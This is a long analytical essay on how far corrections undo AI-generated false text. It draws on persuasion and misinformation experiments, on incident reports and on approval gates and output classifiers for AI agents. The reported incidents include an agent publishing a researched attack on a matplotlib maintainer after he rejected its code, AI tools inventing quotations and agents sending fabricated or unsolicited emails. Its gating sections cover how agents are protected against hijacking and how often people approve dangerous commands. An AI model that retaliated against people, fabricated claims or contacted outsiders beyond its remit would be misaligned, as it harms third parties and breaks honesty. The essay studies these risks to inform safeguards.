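Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, measured choices as well as attitudes. In two online experiments, Americans read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For some candidates the first post made an accusation and the second refuted it, while for others both posts were harmless. The analyses covered 437 people in the first experiment and 517 in the second.

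Candidates with a refuted accusation received lower ratings than those with none (d = 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second). The gap roughly halved within half an hour, but in the second experiment it had shrunk no further two days later. When participants chose between two candidates, they were also less likely to vote for the one with the refuted accusation (d = 0.22 after two days). Ratings were still lower when the analysis included only cases where participants correctly recognised the posts they had seen, including the refutation, so forgetting didn't explain the gap. For votes, this narrower analysis was inconclusive.

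Other experiments are more encouraging. Cohen and colleagues cite one in which a retraction fully countered accusations of immoral behaviour against a fictional stranger who wasn't a politician. In another set of studies, the refuted accusation had no lasting effect, and some participants overcorrected. A pharmacist is more like these strangers than like a candidate. But changing pharmacy is easy, so even slight unease could decide where the newcomer goes.

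Corrections of real political claims also change beliefs more than attitudes. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments that followed the same people over time during the last two months of the 2020 US election. Fact-checks reliably made beliefs more accurate, and the improvement lasted, though it faded. Their effects on attitudes were minuscule. The fading could matter for the newcomer. Cohen's participants remembered accusations better than refutations after a delay, and if she did too, she could gradually return to the belief she had given up.

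### How far AI-written text moves people

Trials of AI persuasion indicate how large a change a correction might have to undo. They mostly test deliberate political argument rather than accidental errors, such as one about a shop, but the trials are large and some followed people for months.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants used it for four weeks before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and participants in one of those groups then each had a single,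 openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

In a side test during the first four weeks, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, they discussed policy with an AI, a human persuader (some were champion debaters) or, as a control, a chatbot that did not discuss politics. In the fourth, the persuaders asked them to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their opinions a second time.

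Google DeepMind's trials, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), measured decisions in more areas. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy, one of two fictitious investment funds or one of two fictitious food supplements. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

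| Trial | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument | 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations) | No later measurement |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 21 percentage points (0.36 standard deviations) | No later measurement |
| Velez and colleagues, favourable account of social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
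| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI asking for donations | 21p more given out of £1 | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |
| Akbulut and colleagues | More action than the cards produced on policy and finance, but not on health | No later measurement |

The covert campaign had so little effect partly because many people in that group had little or no exposure to it. Four in ten never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers had added features to encourage the subject. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although there was a small effect on a broader measure of attitudes.

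The sentence about the pharmacist is also brief, but it may have more effect than the covert chatbot did. The chatbot was mostly arguing with people who already held the opposite view, on a subject they hadn't raised, whereas the newcomer has no opinion of the pharmacist and asked for advice because she was about to act on it.

Much of the change that AI produces disappears by itself. In the policy experiments, people kept about 14 per cent of the initial shift after a median of ten months. In the social media test, about 60 per cent remained after three weeks. A preprint, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that conversations could lower people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. But changes in political opinion may fade faster than a belief about a pharmacist, because people keep hearing other arguments about politics, while the newcomer might never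 hear about Mill Street again.

The donation experiment shows that a text's consequences can last after its influence on people fades. Months later, the conversation no longer made people more generous, but the charity still had the money. Similarly, if the newcomer moves her prescriptions because of the accusation, she probably won't move them back once she has forgotten it.

The same trials suggest that readers may not catch errors themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

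### When somebody corrects the AI

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn when they find out that an assistant has misled them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. Some assistants argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others always argued for the wrong one.

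When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, they followed the assistant with the good record 67 per cent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good one 38 per cent of the time and the bad one 48 per cent, and the track record made no reliable difference. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's claim that a chatbot's errors are visible to its user doesn't hold here, at least for puzzles that most people find hard. The feedback amounted to an immediate correction, and it protected people from the assistant's next mistake. But the experiment didn't test whether a corrected error kept affecting their thinking.

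Sen and Lee (2026) ran the experiment closest to the newcomer's case in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the statement.

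All three corrections lowered belief by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a 7-point scale. People trusted the correction more when it came from Drew, rating its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when it came from Dr. Kerry and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Among the people Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more.

Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own errors, which is sensible if a chatbot improves after a correction. But an assistant may repeat a claim it has withdrawn, and some of Drew's users wrongly took the correction as evidence that the assistant learns. Their continued trust would make them easier to mislead the next time.

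The experiment can't show whether the correction restored people's earlier beliefs. It had no group that never saw the false statements, and participants first rated each statement after Drew had made it. Since the statements were common misconceptions, many participants may have believed them beforehand, in which case the correction left them better informed than they were before the experiment. Sen and Lee also took no measurements after the session and didn't ask anyone to make a decision.

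### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question therefore still seems to be missing. It would combine the warehouse study's control group, Drew's mistake, a decision with something at stake, and a long follow-up. For example, an assistant could help people choose among fictional local services on which they can spend a real voucher. The researchers would assign participants at random to four groups:

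- The assistant gives accurate advice throughout.
- The assistant makes a false accusation against one provider, and nobody corrects it until the study ends.
- The assistant makes the accusation and later corrects it.
- The assistant makes the accusation and another source corrects it.

Some corrections should arrive before people choose, and others afterwards, with a chance to change the choice for a small fee. Some should only deny the accusation, and others should explain the error. All of them should arrive as ordinary notifications, which people can miss, and the analysis should include those who miss them. The researchers would measure participants' beliefs, attitudes and choices, and whether they repeat the accusation to someone else, then measure these again after a week and after three months.

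The main result would be the share of the damage that the correction repairs:

recovery = (corrected − uncorrected) ÷ (never misled − uncorrected)

Suppose that 70 in 100 people choose the Mill Street pharmacy if nobody has misled them, 20 after an uncorrected accusation, and 55 after reading a correction. The accusation reduces the number by 50 and the correction restores 35 of those, so recovery is 70 per cent. If only 60 per cent of people open the correction, and they are otherwise similar to those who don't, 41 in 100 choose Mill Street and recovery falls to 42 per cent. Calculating recovery separately for beliefs, attitudes and choices would show whether readers who accept a correction also act on it.

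To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a remaining effect of d = 0.1, the average in Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled studies, the study would need about 1,570 people in each group, compared with Sen and Lee's 40. Existing trials could supply a cheaper first test. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, but took their measurements before the debriefing. Asking the same questions again after the quiz would have shown how much a very thorough correction undoes.

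### What partial recovery means for the label

On the present evidence, a false sentence that somebody has read is better described as "compensable" than as reversible or irreversible. Corrections undo much of its effect on readers' beliefs, so it usually isn't irreversible, but they often leave some of that effect in place. A side-effect penalty that rises when an assistant corrects itself therefore moves in the wrong direction, because corrections on average bring readers closer to what they believed before.

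But a change is compensable only if the remedy makes the outcome *acceptable*, and we can't determine that by experiment. Nobody will mind if a wrong meeting time still causes slight confusion after a correction. In the invented figures above, the pharmacist would lose 15 customers in every 100 even if all 100 read the correction. The newcomer and the pharmacist might reasonably disagree about whether that is a good recovery.

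The label also depends on when the correction arrives and who reads it, so the same sentence can be compensable for one reader and irreversible for another. A correction that arrives before the newcomer chooses a pharmacy may prevent nearly all the harm, while one that arrives a month later has to change a habit as well as a belief. If she has repeated the story to her neighbour, the correction does nothing for the neighbour unless someone passes it on too.

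Laboratory results could overstate or understate how much a text would still affect the newcomer after a correction. Students have no reason to care what was in a fictional closet, whereas she might look up the pharmacist's licence and be completely reassured. But she might have spent weeks avoiding the shop before she heard the truth, and the longest delay that Cohen and colleagues tested was two days.

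Averages also pose a problem for anyone setting a safety rule, because they don't show how an effect is spread across readers. A remaining effect of d = 0.1 could mean that every reader is very slightly warier of the pharmacist, or that nineteen readers in twenty have recovered completely and the twentieth has moved by two standard deviations. In the first case she might not lose any customers, while in the second one reader in twenty still thinks she is a forger and may be telling other people.

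## Incident reports: agents whose text reached people

In late 2025 and early 2026, AI systems sent text to people who, unlike the participants in those experiments, had not agreed to take part in a study. Some of the recipients published accounts of what happened next. These accounts have no control groups, but they cover things a laboratory study leaves out, such as who writes the correction and what happens to the original text.

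### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed a code submission from an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun". Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model operate a computer with little supervision. The agent had measured its change as 36 per cent faster than the existing code. But matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to be involved in every submission, and Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners.

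Shambaugh describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on his blog. The agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website. It accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh calls the attack defamatory, but that is doubtful for the passages that only guess at his motives.

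The agent then linked to the attack in a comment on the closed submission and published a second post. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists what the agent had done, including "Made it a permanent public record". OpenAI treats permanence as a side effect to avoid, but this list presents it as an achievement. A model's description of its own work is poor evidence of why it did the work. Still, a lack of information about how long blog posts last can't explain this case.

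The same list records that the agent deleted its first comment because it contained a broken link, then posted a new one. The agent was therefore able to withdraw text, and it used that ability to make the attack easier to find.

The agent later apologised, both under the closed submission and in another blog post, but left the attack online. According to Caponetto, someone who retracts a claim should then act as though it no longer stands, so an apology published beside the unaltered accusation is at best a defective retraction. It may not have been a retraction at all, because Shambaugh describes the agent apologising for its behaviour, not withdrawing what it had written about him.

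That left Shambaugh to write the correction. He spent hours on it the same day, hoping to establish his own account before the agent's version spread. In his second post, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the attack, and less often where people had read his reply or the full discussion.

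This slightly resembles the comparison between corrected and uncorrected readers in the experiments, and it points the same way. But these readers chose what to read, and the estimate is one man's impression of comments about himself. People who read only the attack also didn't know that the maintainers had later discussed the change and decided that the gain in speed was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. This weakens the attack considerably, because they would have rejected the code from anyone.

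Shambaugh worried more about software that might read the post later. A person who found it would probably ask him about it, but an employer's chatbot might just report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. Shambaugh writes in his third post that when he asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two commenters there suggested that this happened because people had scattered across the agent's pages a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. If so, strangers had hidden the attack from some AI systems, probably without meaning to.

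He believes his reply has worked "for now". He also thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents operate, recognised this one immediately and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. People with no interest in charting software have since heard of him because of the attack. Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, sympathetically introduced him to its readers as the target of the attack.

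### What the operator said

For several days nobody knew who was running the agent. Its operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation in his fourth post. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told the agent to create a website and "blog frequently", and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a maintainer's comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

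The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". When the agent passed on the complaints about its post, the operator told it to act more professionally.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the record of activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, published the attack eight hours in, and produced long posts faster than anyone could have researched and written them by hand. But the operator is anonymous, could send the agent messages throughout, and has released no logs of what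 they sent.

Gizmodo was more sceptical. It found a template for the agent's blog posts with blanks for a "key insight" and an "interesting finding", which suggests that someone or something had set out in advance how the agent should write about its work. This fits the operator's admission about the blog, but it doesn't show who chose Shambaugh as a subject.

Shambaugh considers the agent's degree of autonomy interesting for safety researchers and unimportant for everyone else. I think he is right when it comes to undoing the text, since the post was equally public whether the agent acted alone or an operator directed it. Autonomy matters more for prevention, because a request for approval might have stopped an agent acting alone, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

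In both versions, the operator could have taken the post down and didn't. The agent carried on for 51 hours after publishing it, and the operator kept the agent running for six days. By then Shambaugh no longer wanted everything removed. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub to keep its account as a public record. Once thousands of people have heard about a text, deleting it also removes the evidence they need to judge whether its target has described it fairly.

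### Quotations nobody spoke

On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair, *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, by Edwards and Orland. It quoted Shambaugh as warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record", but he had never said or written this.

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had tried to read his blog, which blocks AI systems, and had made up plausible quotations when it couldn't. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392*, one of the authors later said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) identifies the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

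The tools gave their text only to Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who took it to be accurate and put it in an article. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian regard this arrangement as recoverable, because a person sees the text first and decides what to do with it. Edwards could have checked the text against the real post, which was on a public web page. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received ChatGPT's false accusation against Mark Walters, was in a similar position. Both men had good reason to know that chatbots make things up, but Riehl checked the source before publishing anything.

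Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day. MediaPost reproduces the first notice, which said only that the story "did not meet our standards". Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) said that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

The first notice only retracted the article, without identifying the error. Shambaugh reports that this had already led to the mistaken idea that the facts of the wider story were wrong, rather than the site's coverage of it. He asked the site to restore the full text, including the false quotation from him, and state exactly what was wrong. Readers who can see the error can also see that the rest of the story doesn't depend on it.

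Withdrawal didn't remove every copy either, since Shambaugh linked to an archived version and another copy appeared on a personal website. The invented quotation by itself probably did Shambaugh little harm, because it reads much like things he had actually written. Edwards was harmed far more, because Ars Technica dismissed him, as Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) confirmed. Even if every reader had accepted the correction, he would still have lost his job, because the site objected to his relying on the text in the first place.

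Shambaugh sees the site's response as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame, more than 1,300 of them commented on the editor's statement, and the publication had a reputation to protect. The agent's attack had no identifiable publisher for days, so he could ask only the agent for a retraction.

### Emails that reached nobody, and some that did

AI Village is a public project in which several models, each with its own computer and internet access, work towards goals set by the organiser, AI Digest. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, made-up details or possibly lies.

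AI Village's organisers are reluctant to call the false claims lies. They report running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without ever seeing one state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. Whether an agent intended to deceive makes little difference to a charity that receives a false claim, but it matters for predicting what the agents will write next.

The agents had also made up many of the addresses. A message to an address that doesn't exist comes back undelivered, so any false claim in it misleads no one. Such an email completes only the first of the five stages. Counting all 300 attempts as irreversible actions would include many emails that changed nothing outside the project's own computers.

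Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would nevertheless put every attempt in its top class, R4, because the agents intended to deliver content to outsiders. That rule is sensible to apply before an agent acts, since an agent that invents an address can't rule out that it belongs to someone. But R4 is too high a rating for the harm the attempts actually did.

The next batch of emails reached real inboxes. On 25 December 2025 the organisers gave the agents the goal of performing "random acts of kindness". The agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, for decades of innovation.

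*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the email and Pike's response on social media. Pike cursed the people responsible, condemned the money and equipment that go into AI, and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained too.

Pike objected to receiving the email, not to any inaccuracy in it, so no correction can help. If the agent had apologised by email, it would have sent him a second unsolicited message. OpenAI counted generated text as a side effect because it takes up the user's time, but these emails took up the time of people who weren't users.

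Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience". The organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and the agents began designing an opt-in system. Like the Munich injunction, the new instruction protects people who haven't yet received anything, but it doesn't help those who had already opened their thank-you notes.

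One such email takes perhaps a minute to read, which is hardly a serious harm. The harm grows when many agents write to the same few people. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers coping with a flood of poor submissions from agents. James Ranson, who maintains the Trickster project, told Axios that he and others were "just praying" not to become the next target. Even when volunteers reject these submissions, they can't recover the time spent reading them.

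### The incidents by stage

| Text | How far it got | What anyone withdrew | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on Shambaugh | Passed on widely | Nothing; the agent apologised but left the post up | Copies, readers who believed it, and the hours he spent replying |
| The invented quotations | Relied on by a reporter, then passed on to readers | The whole article, on the same day | Copies, confusion about the retraction, and a lost job |
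| Emails to invented addresses | Generated but never delivered | Nothing, and nothing needed it | No effect on any reader |
| The Christmas emails | Read, and in Pike's case passed on | Nothing; the organisers changed the agents' instructions | Lost time and anger |

Only Ars Technica tried deletion, which removed the main copy but not what people had learned from it, as we would expect if text is "impossible to unread". But what people remembered caused little of the damage. Remembering the invented quotation hardly harms readers or Shambaugh. The lasting losses were a reporter's job, a volunteer's working day and some people's good opinion of a man they had never met. Each would need a different remedy, and only the last is the kind of loss a correction can repair.

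The people who objected to the texts also helped to spread them. Shambaugh quoted the attack at length to answer it, and Pike's complaint drew press attention to a private thank-you note. As Connor Desai and Reimers might have predicted, Shambaugh's reply must have introduced the accusation to many of his readers, but they at least saw it with his answer, which is better than finding it alone on the agent's website. Someone in his position has to choose between a small audience that has read only the attack and a much larger one that has read both sides.

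### The cases nobody reports

These incidents became known because they were strange and the people involved could write about them. Shambaugh understood the technology, had a blog and could spare a day. He expects the next thousand targets won't be ready, and many of them may never appear in an incident database. The pharmacist on Mill Street would notice she had fewer customers, but she would have no reason to connect this with a sentence an AI generated for a stranger.

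Harmless messages also go unreported, because people don't usually contact journalists about a thank-you note they enjoyed or deleted unread. Case reports therefore miss both the harms and the successes that drew no attention, and readers can't tell from the reports which group is larger. The reports can show that something is possible, such as an agent's post reaching thousands of readers before its operator has looked at it, but not how often it happens.

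AI Village comes closest to providing a rate, because its organisers keep a public archive of what the agents do. The agents sent hundreds of emails at Christmas, and the accounts name three people who complained. That is about 1 in 100 recipients, but the number who minded is unknown, because some never opened the email and others may have been annoyed without telling anyone. The models also date from 2025, so their errors are a poor guide to how often current models make things up.

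Uncertainty about steering also affects any count of such cases. If Shambaugh's odds are right, a researcher who classifies his case as "agent acted alone" has a one in four chance of being wrong. The operator's messages to the agent would help settle the question, but they exist only on one anonymous person's accounts.

Anthropic's study of tool calls estimated how often calls were irreversible, but it didn't track how the emails among them affected their readers. Incident reports, by contrast, describe what happened to a few readers but not how many messages were sent. A chat reply that drives away a pharmacist's customers would probably be missing from both, because the study left out ordinary replies and the pharmacist would have nothing to report.

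## What it would mean to gate text, and what gates cost

An approval prompt might have stopped the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but the agent's operator would also have had to approve every harmless post about a bug fix. A gate has to hold texts before anyone knows which ones are wrong, so most of the work and delay it causes is for texts that were fine.

### A gate at each stage

The earliest place for a gate is between generation and delivery. An *output classifier* is a second model that examines a reply as the first model produces it, and can block it or send it back for another attempt. To stop the sentence about the Mill Street pharmacist, the classifier would need a way to look up her licence.

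A *delay* holds a finished text for a set time before delivering it. Many email programs offer one called "undo send", which lets the user cancel a message before it leaves. A delay helps only if a person or program checks the text in that time. Otherwise, a false message still arrives, only later. An agent's email could wait ten minutes while a slower program looks up the pharmacist in the professional register.

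*Human approval* puts a person at the same point. A reviewer can easily see that an email is addressed to the wrong client or sounds rude, but can't tell whether a licence is valid unless the software shows a source. Approval also makes no sense for an ordinary chat reply when the approver is also the recipient, because the newcomer would have to read the sentence about the pharmacist to decide whether she should read it.

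A *check before anyone acts* lets the text through and is meant to stop the consequences. For example, a pharmacy's app could show the newcomer the register entry for Mill Street before it transfers her prescriptions. She would probably stay with her pharmacist, but she would already have read the accusation.

This kind of gate is easier to build when the reader is a program, because a warning can be attached to what a program reads more reliably than to what people tell each other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's programming agent, where a separate program scans web pages and files before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scanner adds a warning that the agent reads along with the content. When one agent hands a job to another, a classifier reviews the second agent's actions before the results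 come back, and it also responds to problems by adding a warning instead of discarding the work.

The last option is to *limit onward sharing*. A company can restrict what its own agent forwards. In Claude Code, a classifier checks whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted place, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A company has far less control over what the newcomer shares. Removing the share button or labelling copied text might slow her down, but she can still tell her neighbour.

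### Why a reply that appears word by word is hard to check

Chat assistants usually show a reply as the model writes it, which developers call streaming. A check on the whole reply can't start until the model has written the last word, and by then the reader has seen everything before it. The company running the assistant therefore has to choose between showing unchecked text and making people wait until the reply is finished and checked.

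When a reply must be checked in full before the reader sees any of it, most of the delay comes from generating the reply. The guard model in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 36 milliseconds to judge a reply, and the replies in the paper's test averaged 160 tokens. A model that writes 20 tokens a second needs eight seconds to produce a reply of that length. The reader sees an empty screen during that time, and the check accounts for less than half of one per cent of the wait. Even so, according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails inspect a reply only once it is complete.

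Checking every word as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on how it ends. "The pharmacist on Mill Street lost her licence" is an accusation if it continues "for forging prescriptions" and an anecdote if it continues "and found it behind the till". Yu and colleagues criticise word-by-word guards for this reason and for having to run so often.

Their compromise is to check one sentence at a time. The software holds each sentence in a buffer while the guard judges the reply so far, and the main model carries on writing the next sentence in the meantime. The reader is always about a sentence behind the model. Yu and colleagues estimated the extra delay by replaying finished replies at different speeds:

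| Method | Extra delay | When the reader sees the first words |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply at the end | 36 ms | After the model has finished |
| Pause the model after each sentence | 576 ms | After the first sentence |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens a second, 102.5 ms at 320 | After the first sentence |

The delay increases at 320 tokens a second because the model finishes a sentence before the guard has checked the previous one. The method also uses more computing, since the guard runs about sixteen times per reply instead of once. Stopping unsafe replies early offsets some of this, saving the main model between 64 and 451 tokens on average, depending on the test set.

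The larger drawback is wrongly blocked replies. The guard caught 90.5 per cent of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged an average of 7.41 per cent of safe ones across five test sets, with rates ranging from 4.49 to 15.2 per cent. Some rival guards did far worse, and LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 59.41 per cent of the safe replies in one set. A guard that judges a reply sixteen times has sixteen chances to be wrong about it. These test sets consist largely of prompts about dangerous subjects, so I expect a much lower rate on questions about pharmacies, though it may not be zero.

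Such a guard also probably would not help the pharmacist much. Yu and colleagues trained it to recognise unsafe content in eight categories, not to check whether factual claims are true. Early detection works partly because an answer that explains how to commit a crime is usually recognisable from the start. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports a monitor that read, on average, only the first 18 per cent of a reply's tokens and did about as well as a check of the whole reply. But the sentence about Mill Street could be the last one in an otherwise excellent answer, and nothing in the first 18 per cent would reveal it.

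Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes that business customers can choose between. By default, the system collects text in chunks and releases each chunk only after the filter has passed it. In the alternative mode, readers see each word immediately and the filter checks it afterwards, so the warning about a bad passage can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. By then, a reader could have read thirteen sentences as long as the 73-character one about the pharmacist. Microsoft advises customers who choose this mode to build software that removes the passage from the screen once the warning arrives.

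Microsoft (2023) at first offered the faster mode only to approved customers with suitable uses, because some harmful text might get through. Any customer can now turn it on, though the company still recommends the slower mode for public chatbots in regulated industries. Some customers evidently value speed enough to accept a filter that works after delivery.

### Approval rules in current agents

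Developers have mostly required human approval at the point where text leaves the conversation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an earlier browser agent, sorted actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it, and required confirmation before the agent sent an email.

OpenAI's current guidance for developers who let its models operate a browser or desktop divides risky actions into three levels. The user has to take over for a few, such as the last step of changing a password. For others, such as uploading a file, permission in the original request is enough. At the level in between, the agent must ask immediately before it acts. This level includes sending, posting or "otherwise representing the user to a third party", so a user who begins with "email this letter to my landlord" still has to confirm the email.

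Under the same guidance, agents should finish all the safe work before asking for confirmation, then explain the action and its risk, and combine several imminent risky steps into one request. This reduces the number of prompts and lets the user approve a finished email instead of a plan to write one. For sensitive data, however, the agent has to ask before typing it into a form, because OpenAI counts the typing as transmission. OpenAI justifies confirmation in general by listing data transmission among hard-to-reverse actions. But developers have to build these pauses themselves, so the guidance offers no protection when a developer ignores it.

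Mistral AI, a French developer, has a similar rule in Work, its agent for office tasks. Its *Safety and approvals* explains that Work pauses for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected system. The user can approve the action once, decline it, or choose "Always allow", which lets Work use that function without asking again for the rest of the session. Mistral AI also offers developers a setting that keeps a tool call pending until somebody allows or denies it.

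Work also has a stop button, but Mistral AI warns users not to depend on it. If the action has already reached the external system, it says, they should "consider it as done". Work doesn't delay the message to give anyone time to press the button.

Mistral AI goes further than most by giving users a checklist for text that Work has produced, whether or not a tool will send it. The company asks them to compare names, dates and numbers with the source, and to read anything meant for a customer or other outsider in full. Benj Edwards would have kept his job if he had checked the quotations in his article against the source. But the checklist is advice that the software doesn't enforce.

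Google promises a little less. The agent in its Chrome browser "aims to ask" before sending communications or submitting forms, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google's *The new era of browsing* adds posting on social media to the list. Google says its safeguards don't guarantee protection and that users are responsible for what the agent does, including its mistakes.

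Anthropic has moved away from having its browser agent ask before every action. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode the agent asks before each action, in automatic mode a program checks each action and blocks what looks unsafe, and in the third mode there are no checks. Automatic mode is the default in the newer version of the side panel. In every mode, some actions are prohibited, such as permanently deleting an email, and others always require the user's approval, such as entering sensitive information into a website. Sending a message is in neither group. Anthropic instead advises users to "stay close" when the agent sends messages in their name, or to switch back to manual mode.

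So in this product deleting an email is forbidden, while sending one may need no approval. Since a deleted email may be the only copy and most sent emails do no harm, this is easy to defend for the user's own interests, but harder to defend for the people the emails are about. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a user who draws the line differently. Kai, an engineer, uses automatic mode for all his coding but goes back to manual mode when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, and he looks at each review himself first.

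None of these rules covers an ordinary reply. Claude Code excludes replies deliberately. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to the user so that the agent's text can't influence the classifier's decision. This is a good way to judge actions, but it means the classifier would receive the sentence about the pharmacist if the agent put it in the body of an email, and not if the agent wrote it in a reply.

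### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates alone are little evidence that users approve prompts carelessly, because most of the requests were probably fine and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), and the automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

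Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Frequent prompts seem to make people careless, though part of the decline may be because the testers who got through fifty prompts were fast clickers from the beginning.

These figures may not apply directly to text. The testers reviewed computer commands, which are tedious to read, in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. A person about to send an email in her own name has more reason to read it. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, 13.6 per cent is so low that human approval would look weak even after a large correction.

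Users do pay attention to some requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and are written for people to read, and people have opinions about them. A draft of a public post is more like a plan than a command, so approval might work better for posts than the experiment suggests, though nobody appears to have tested this.

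People turn off permission prompts when there are too many. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks bypassed. The guard that Waghmare and Sufi replayed would have prompted the user an average of about 1.5 times per harmless run, often enough for users to get into the habit of approving without reading.

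Automated checks don't get tired, but they make mistakes of both kinds. Anthropic measured an earlier version of its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Version of the classifier | Harmless calls it blocked | Overreaching actions it missed |
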